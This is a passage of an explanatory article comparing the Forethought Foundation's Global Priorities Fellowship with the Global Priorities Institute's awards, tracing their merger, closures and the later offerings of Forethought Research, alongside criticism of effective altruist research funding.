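Published criticism of the fellowship itself is hard to find, but several critics object to how effective altruists fund research. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, argue that the movement's members try to steer academic work towards their goals and to reshape whole fields of expertise. The paper's evidence comes from tropical diseases, lab-grown meat and AI safety, not from philosophy or economics departments. Axios' *Effective altruism* (2022) reported that two of the movement's largest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had funded a summer boot camp on the economics of innovation for PhD students.

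The philosopher Alice Crary writes in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021) that effective altruists pressed animal organisations to change their missions to secure money, and that advocates who objected often kept quiet for fear of alienating donors. A doctoral student who hopes for renewed funding could feel the same pressure. The philosopher David Thorstad writes in *Billionaire philanthropy* (2024) that a small number of donors control much of effective altruism's money, so their opinions strongly affect what gets funded.

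The foundation had a partial answer, since it explicitly invited research that criticised longtermism, and some of its fellows examined difficult questions about it. Wilkinson's foundation profile described his interest in whether the case for longtermism survives if every action has endless consequences, nearly all of them unforeseeable. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, took up the worry that a theory is flawed if it lets very small chances of huge benefits decide what we do. Thorstad's career is also relevant, although he worked for GPI and not the foundation. In *Reflective Altruism*, a funding request for the blog where he publishes his criticism, he wrote that he was working on longtermism at the institute.

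The foundation published no figures on how many critics applied or won, so it is unclear whether inviting them made a difference. None of the 51 profiles on the two lists mentions opposition to longtermism. Applicants in 2022 had to describe their interest in global priorities research or effective altruism, which may have put off people who thought both were mistaken.

Crary's later essay, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, raises a harder problem. She argues that the puzzles of population ethics, such as whether adding happy people makes the world better, arise only for people who accept an abstract, calculating approach to morality, and that philosophers should dissolve these puzzles rather than try to solve them. Paying people to work on a question can influence a discipline even if the donor welcomes every possible answer.

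A student whose university already paid the fees and living costs could ignore the foundation's wishes at little risk, since the stipend was only £5,000. This weakens both the critics' worry about the foundation's influence and the claim that the stipend changed what people studied. Full funding for a degree would have given the foundation much more power over a student's choices. Without the recipients' names, however, outsiders can't check whether their work followed the donors' views.

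## How the awards differed from those of the Global Priorities Institute

The Forethought Foundation paid students wherever they were studying, while GPI supported people who were already at Oxford or willing to go there. GPI gave prizes and scholarships to Oxford students and invited young researchers to its Early Career Conference Programme (ECCP) each summer. It also hired economics graduates who were thinking of doing a doctorate.

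| Award | Who could hold it | What it provided | What the holder did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought Foundation's Global Priorities Fellowship (2022 terms) | Master's and PhD students at any university; postdocs without the stipend | £5,000 a year for up to two years, coaching, an event in Oxford | Research related to global priorities |
| GPI's Parfit and Atkinson Memorial Prizes (2019) | Oxford graduate students in philosophy or economics | £5,000 a year for up to nine terms, office space | A separate research project at GPI for one term |
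| GPI's Parfit Scholarship (2019–2023) | Students starting an Oxford doctorate in philosophy | Fees and at least £19,000 a year for three years | A thesis relevant to global priorities |
| GPI's Atkinson Scholarship (2019–2023) | Students starting an Oxford doctorate in economics | Fees and at least £19,000 a year for two years, then one to three years' funding from the Economics Department | A thesis relevant to global priorities |
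| GPI's ECCP (2022 terms) | PhD students, postdocs and early-career faculty from any university | Four weeks' supervision, travel, accommodation | A research project and a conference talk |
| GPI's predoctoral posts (2022 terms) | Graduates in economics or a similar subject | A salary of £29,614 to £35,326 for one or two years | Full-time research work |

### Prizes and scholarships for Oxford students

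The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) named one prize after Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who founded the study of population ethics, and the other after Tony Atkinson, an economist who devised a widely used measure of inequality. The philosophy prize, described in GPI's *The winner of the Derek Parfit Memorial Prize has been announced*, was for students already taking a DPhil, Oxford's name for a PhD, or a BPhil, a shorter graduate degree. The economics prize, described in GPI's *The Sir Tony Atkinson Memorial Prize*, had the same terms for economists taking a DPhil or an MPhil, Oxford's two-year master's degree. GPI planned to choose at most two winners across both subjects in April 2019.

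A winner could receive at most £15,000 over nine terms, which is three years at Oxford. A Forethought fellow could receive the same amount in three years under the foundation's original conditions, but GPI required more work from its winners. It expected them to spend Trinity term, in early summer, on a project separate from their degree work, and it advised applicants to ask their supervisors first because the project could take a lot of time.

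GPI's Parfit Scholarships were much larger than the foundation's awards and were for students about to start a doctorate, so they could determine whether someone came to Oxford at all. According to *The Parfit Scholarship*, GPI judged applicants on academic excellence, the relevance of their proposed thesis, and their likely contribution to global priorities research over their careers. GPI funded theses that were already in the field, whereas the foundation welcomed newcomers.

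GPI awarded at most two scholarships a year across philosophy and economics, or at most ten from 2019 to 2023. The foundation's list of fellows for 2022 alone has 37 names. By June 2022, GPI's *Our team* page listed two Parfit Scholars (Toby Newberry and Elliott Thornley) and three Atkinson Scholars (Emily Oehlsen, Philip Trammell and Michael Wulfsohn).

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) offered an economics scholarship that could last longer than its philosophy scholarship but cost the institute less. GPI paid for the first two years, and Oxford's Department of Economics paid for the remaining one to three, depending on whether the student entered the doctorate directly, after an Oxford MPhil, or through a combined course. For students with no other funding, GPI's share of the living costs was at least £38,000 for an economist and at least £57,000 for a philosopher.

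### How the sums compare

Three years of the Parfit Scholarship provided at least £57,000 for living costs, as well as fees. In 2022, Forethought fellows could receive the stipend at most twice, for a total of £10,000, and had to fund their fees from other sources.

But many Parfit Scholars would probably not have drawn the full amount. GPI expected many of them to have other funding for the first three years of their doctorate. In that case, GPI would start paying when the other funding ran out, giving the student four funded years in total. A scholar with three years of outside funding would therefore have received about one year's support from GPI, or £19,000 plus fees. Even that was worth far more than the stipend in any one year, and it came at a useful time, since many doctoral students run out of money before they finish writing.

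The foundation's closest equivalent to GPI's Parfit Scholarships was full funding for a degree, rather than the stipend. This funding could in principle have been worth as much as a Parfit Scholarship, or more at an expensive American university. The foundation did not publish a minimum sum or a yearly limit on the number of awards, whereas GPI published both, so its applicants could estimate roughly what was available.

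### Summer visits and research jobs

The ECCP began in the summer of 2018. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) reported that in its second year the programme brought 14 researchers to Oxford for up to about eight weeks. By 2022 it ran for four weeks in June. Each participant worked with a GPI researcher on a project, often one unrelated to their earlier work, and then presented it at a conference. GPI gave a prize for the best paper. Participants in 2022 also attended a two-day workshop with more senior academics.

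GPI used the programme partly to find future staff. Its 2018–19 report described the ECCP and its workshops as ways of building a "hiring pipeline". In 2022 GPI was still particularly interested in applicants who might move into the field, whether at GPI or in academic jobs elsewhere. Some people it had supported did join the institute, including Thornley, whom its *History of GPI* lists among the staff.

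The predoctoral posts were full-time university jobs for people who had not yet started a doctorate. They were open to anyone with a first degree in economics or a related subject, and to students in their final undergraduate year. The Global Priorities Institute's *Pre-doctoral Research Fellow in Economics*, a job description from 2020, divides the work into three roughly equal parts: assisting a member of the economics faculty, doing independent research on the institute's questions, and helping to plan its research. It gives a salary of £29,176 to £34,804. The salary was slightly higher in the 2022 round, advertised in EconJobMarket's *Pre-Doctoral Research Fellow in Economics*.

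When the Global Priorities Institute announced its predoctoral posts, it expected to take about two people in the first year. It explained that many young economics graduates wanted to work on global priorities, but there were few senior economists to teach them. A predoctoral post would give them the research training they needed to get into a leading doctoral programme. The foundation's stipend could help them only after they had won a place on a degree.

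GPI was also stricter about subject matter. Its announcement discouraged people who planned careers in "mainstream development economics or domestic policy analysis", while the foundation chose several development economists as fellows, including Lisa Ho. GPI was somewhat less strict in its 2020 job description, which stated a particular interest in longtermism but strongly encouraged applicants from other areas of global priorities research. Applicants who passed the first stage still had to answer questions by video for 20 minutes about their interest in effective altruism and global priorities research.

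GPI later listed 14 placements of former predoctoral researchers, including two each at Chicago and the London School of Economics. The foundation left a less complete record of its fellows' results. But GPI did not publish how many people had held the posts, and anyone it picked from a competitive field might have entered a good programme anyway.

### Why the division between Oxford and elsewhere does not hold

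GPI's prizes and scholarships were for Oxford students and the foundation's were for everyone else, in line with the founders' plan to divide the work between Oxford and other universities. The other awards were not divided this way.

Three of the 14 fellows from 2019 who returned the following year were at Oxford: Petra Kosonen in philosophy, and Trammell and Max Negele in economics. Four of the 37 fellows in 2022 were also at Oxford. GPI opened the ECCP to researchers from any university. Owen Clifton, a doctoral student at Queen's University in Canada, held both an ECCP place and the foundation's fellowship in 2022. At GPI he studied whether people who think morality is not only about good consequences should still be longtermists. Fırat Akova, who took his doctorate at Warwick, was also both a Forethought fellow and an ECCP participant, and worked at GPI on how to represent future generations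 in politics.

Trammell, who also worked for the foundation, fits the division least. GPI listed him in 2022 as both an Atkinson Scholar and a research affiliate. It is unclear whether he ever received the scholarship and the foundation's stipend at the same time.

Other people moved between the two organisations. Maxime Cugnon de Sévricourt was a predoctoral researcher at GPI before he began a doctorate at Georgetown, where he became a Forethought fellow in 2022. Hayden Wilkinson was a Forethought fellow in 2019 and had a postdoctoral job at GPI by June 2022. GPI's final list of publications also includes papers by fellows who had studied at other universities, such as Karri Heikkinen, Leora Sung and Tyler John.

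Open Philanthropy funded both organisations. By late 2019 GPI had received grants of £2.5 million from Open Philanthropy and £3 million from private donors. Open Philanthropy's grant to the foundation was about a ninth of what it had given GPI. In effect, a few donors supported the same small field through both organisations.

All of GPI's awards required students to spend time in Oxford, whether for four weeks or for a whole doctorate. Until 2023, the foundation's stipend did not require this, so a fellow could accept it and stay in Melbourne or Boston.

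### How the stipend became tied to a visit

By 2022 the two organisations were using a joint application. Everyone who won a place on the ECCP became a Global Priorities Fellow unless they opted out, and the students among them received the £5,000. Students could also apply for the fellowship alone, and master's students had to because the ECCP did not accept them.

For 2023 the organisations merged the two programmes into the Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship. A notice on PhilEvents, a philosophy events site, listed a deadline of 15 January and a visit from 12 June to 7 July. The foundation funded a £5,000 stipend for each fellow still in graduate study, and GPI provided the supervisors and the four-week programme. Fellows also received travel and accommodation, as ECCP participants had. GPI probably paid for these, although the terms do not specify who did.

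Each fellow had to present a proposal for a new research project at a closing workshop. Those who completed the project could present it at GPI's workshop the following June and compete for a prize. GPI also promised a reunion that month, where fellows could meet the next year's group.

The merger helped master's students, who could now get four weeks of supervision in Oxford as well as the money. It also ensured that every fellow met other researchers, which may have been the most valuable part of the old scheme. It partly addressed the concern that the foundation was paying for work students would have done anyway, because fellows had to plan a new project and so at least think about a new question, whereas a doctoral student with a stipend can carry on with an existing thesis. However, fellows were only required to produce a plan, and many research plans are never carried out.

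Students who could not spend most of June and early July in Oxford lost the most. A student with young children, a summer job or fieldwork abroad could have held the old fellowship but not the new one. People about to start a degree may also have become ineligible, since the Global Priorities Institute later asked for current students. At least three of the 2022 fellows, including Heikkinen, were about to begin doctorates when the foundation announced that year's group. The later terms mention neither the coaching nor a second year's stipend.

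The new programme was probably smaller as well, because each fellow needed a room and a supervisor, but neither organisation published the size of the 2023 group. Neither seems to have explained publicly why they merged the programmes. They already shared a set of applicants and a selection process, so they may have wanted to stop running two schemes for the same people.

### The closures of 2024 and 2025

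The merged fellowship seems to have run only once. GPI cancelled the 2024 round, so the 2023 fellows had no new group to meet at their promised reunion. GPI stopped awarding scholarships at the same time, and its *Current job openings* confirmed that none were available in 2024. Students therefore lost both the large and small awards within a year.

GPI planned to bring the fellowship back from 15 June to 10 July 2025. In its announcement, GPI named the Forethought Foundation as the source of the £5,000 stipend but marked the amount as "to be confirmed". GPI wrote at the top of the page that applications would open in autumn or winter 2024, but further down it gave autumn or winter 2025. The later date was probably a mistake, since it fell months after the programme was due to finish.

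There is no public sign that the 2025 programme took place, or that anyone took over its funding from the foundation, which had closed by then. GPI closed at the end of July 2025, three weeks after the last planned day of the visit, so it could not have held the reunion or follow-up workshop that its terms promised for 2026. In its closing statement, GPI praised its summer fellowship for introducing many early-career researchers to the field, but did not say how many had taken part or which years it had run.

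An Atkinson Scholar who started in autumn 2023 would have reached the end of GPI's two years of payments at about the time GPI closed, and the Department of Economics was due to pay from then on. A Parfit Scholar who started at the same time would have been owed at least one more year of payments. GPI or the university may well have set the money aside in advance, but neither seems to have published the arrangements.

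### What Forethought Research offers students

MacAskill's later organisation, Forethought Research, did not continue the awards. In *Congrats on launching the org*, an EA Forum discussion of its launch, a team member said they had wound down the foundation's past activities, including its fellowships. The new team had started work in mid-2024 and used the old foundation to help set up its operations, so the continuity was mainly legal and administrative.

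In August 2026, Forethought's *Careers* page listed an operations job and two general invitations to express interest in working there, but no stipends, scholarships or fellowships for students. The organisation had 15 staff, according to Forethought's *Operations Associate / Manager*, and planned to pilot a programme later that year to help people found new projects based on its research, rather than to support people writing a thesis.

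Forethought's junior research posts are a little like GPI's predoctoral ones. Its *(Senior) Research Fellow* describes a hiring round that closed in November 2025. Research fellows would mostly work with senior colleagues at first and spend 20 to 50 per cent of their time exploring their own ideas. But the usual salary in Britain was £80,000 to £105,000, and the job was not meant as preparation for a doctorate. Forethought was also open to visitors for three to twelve months, which might suit a doctoral student able to take leave.

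The closest equivalent to the ECCP is mentoring through MATS, a separate research training programme. MATS's *Forethought* page lists three Forethought researchers as mentors, and each scholar meets one of them weekly to work on a project. Prior research experience or knowledge of philosophy or economics helps but is not required, so a graduate student in either field could reasonably apply.

Unlike the old awards, none of this pays a student to pursue a degree at their own university. The range of subjects is also narrower. The mentors want projects on strategy for a world with advanced AI, such as how to govern space or prevent a small group from seizing power. A student writing about fair treatment of future generations might find a place by connecting the topic to AI, but one comparing malaria programmes with other uses of the same money probably would not.
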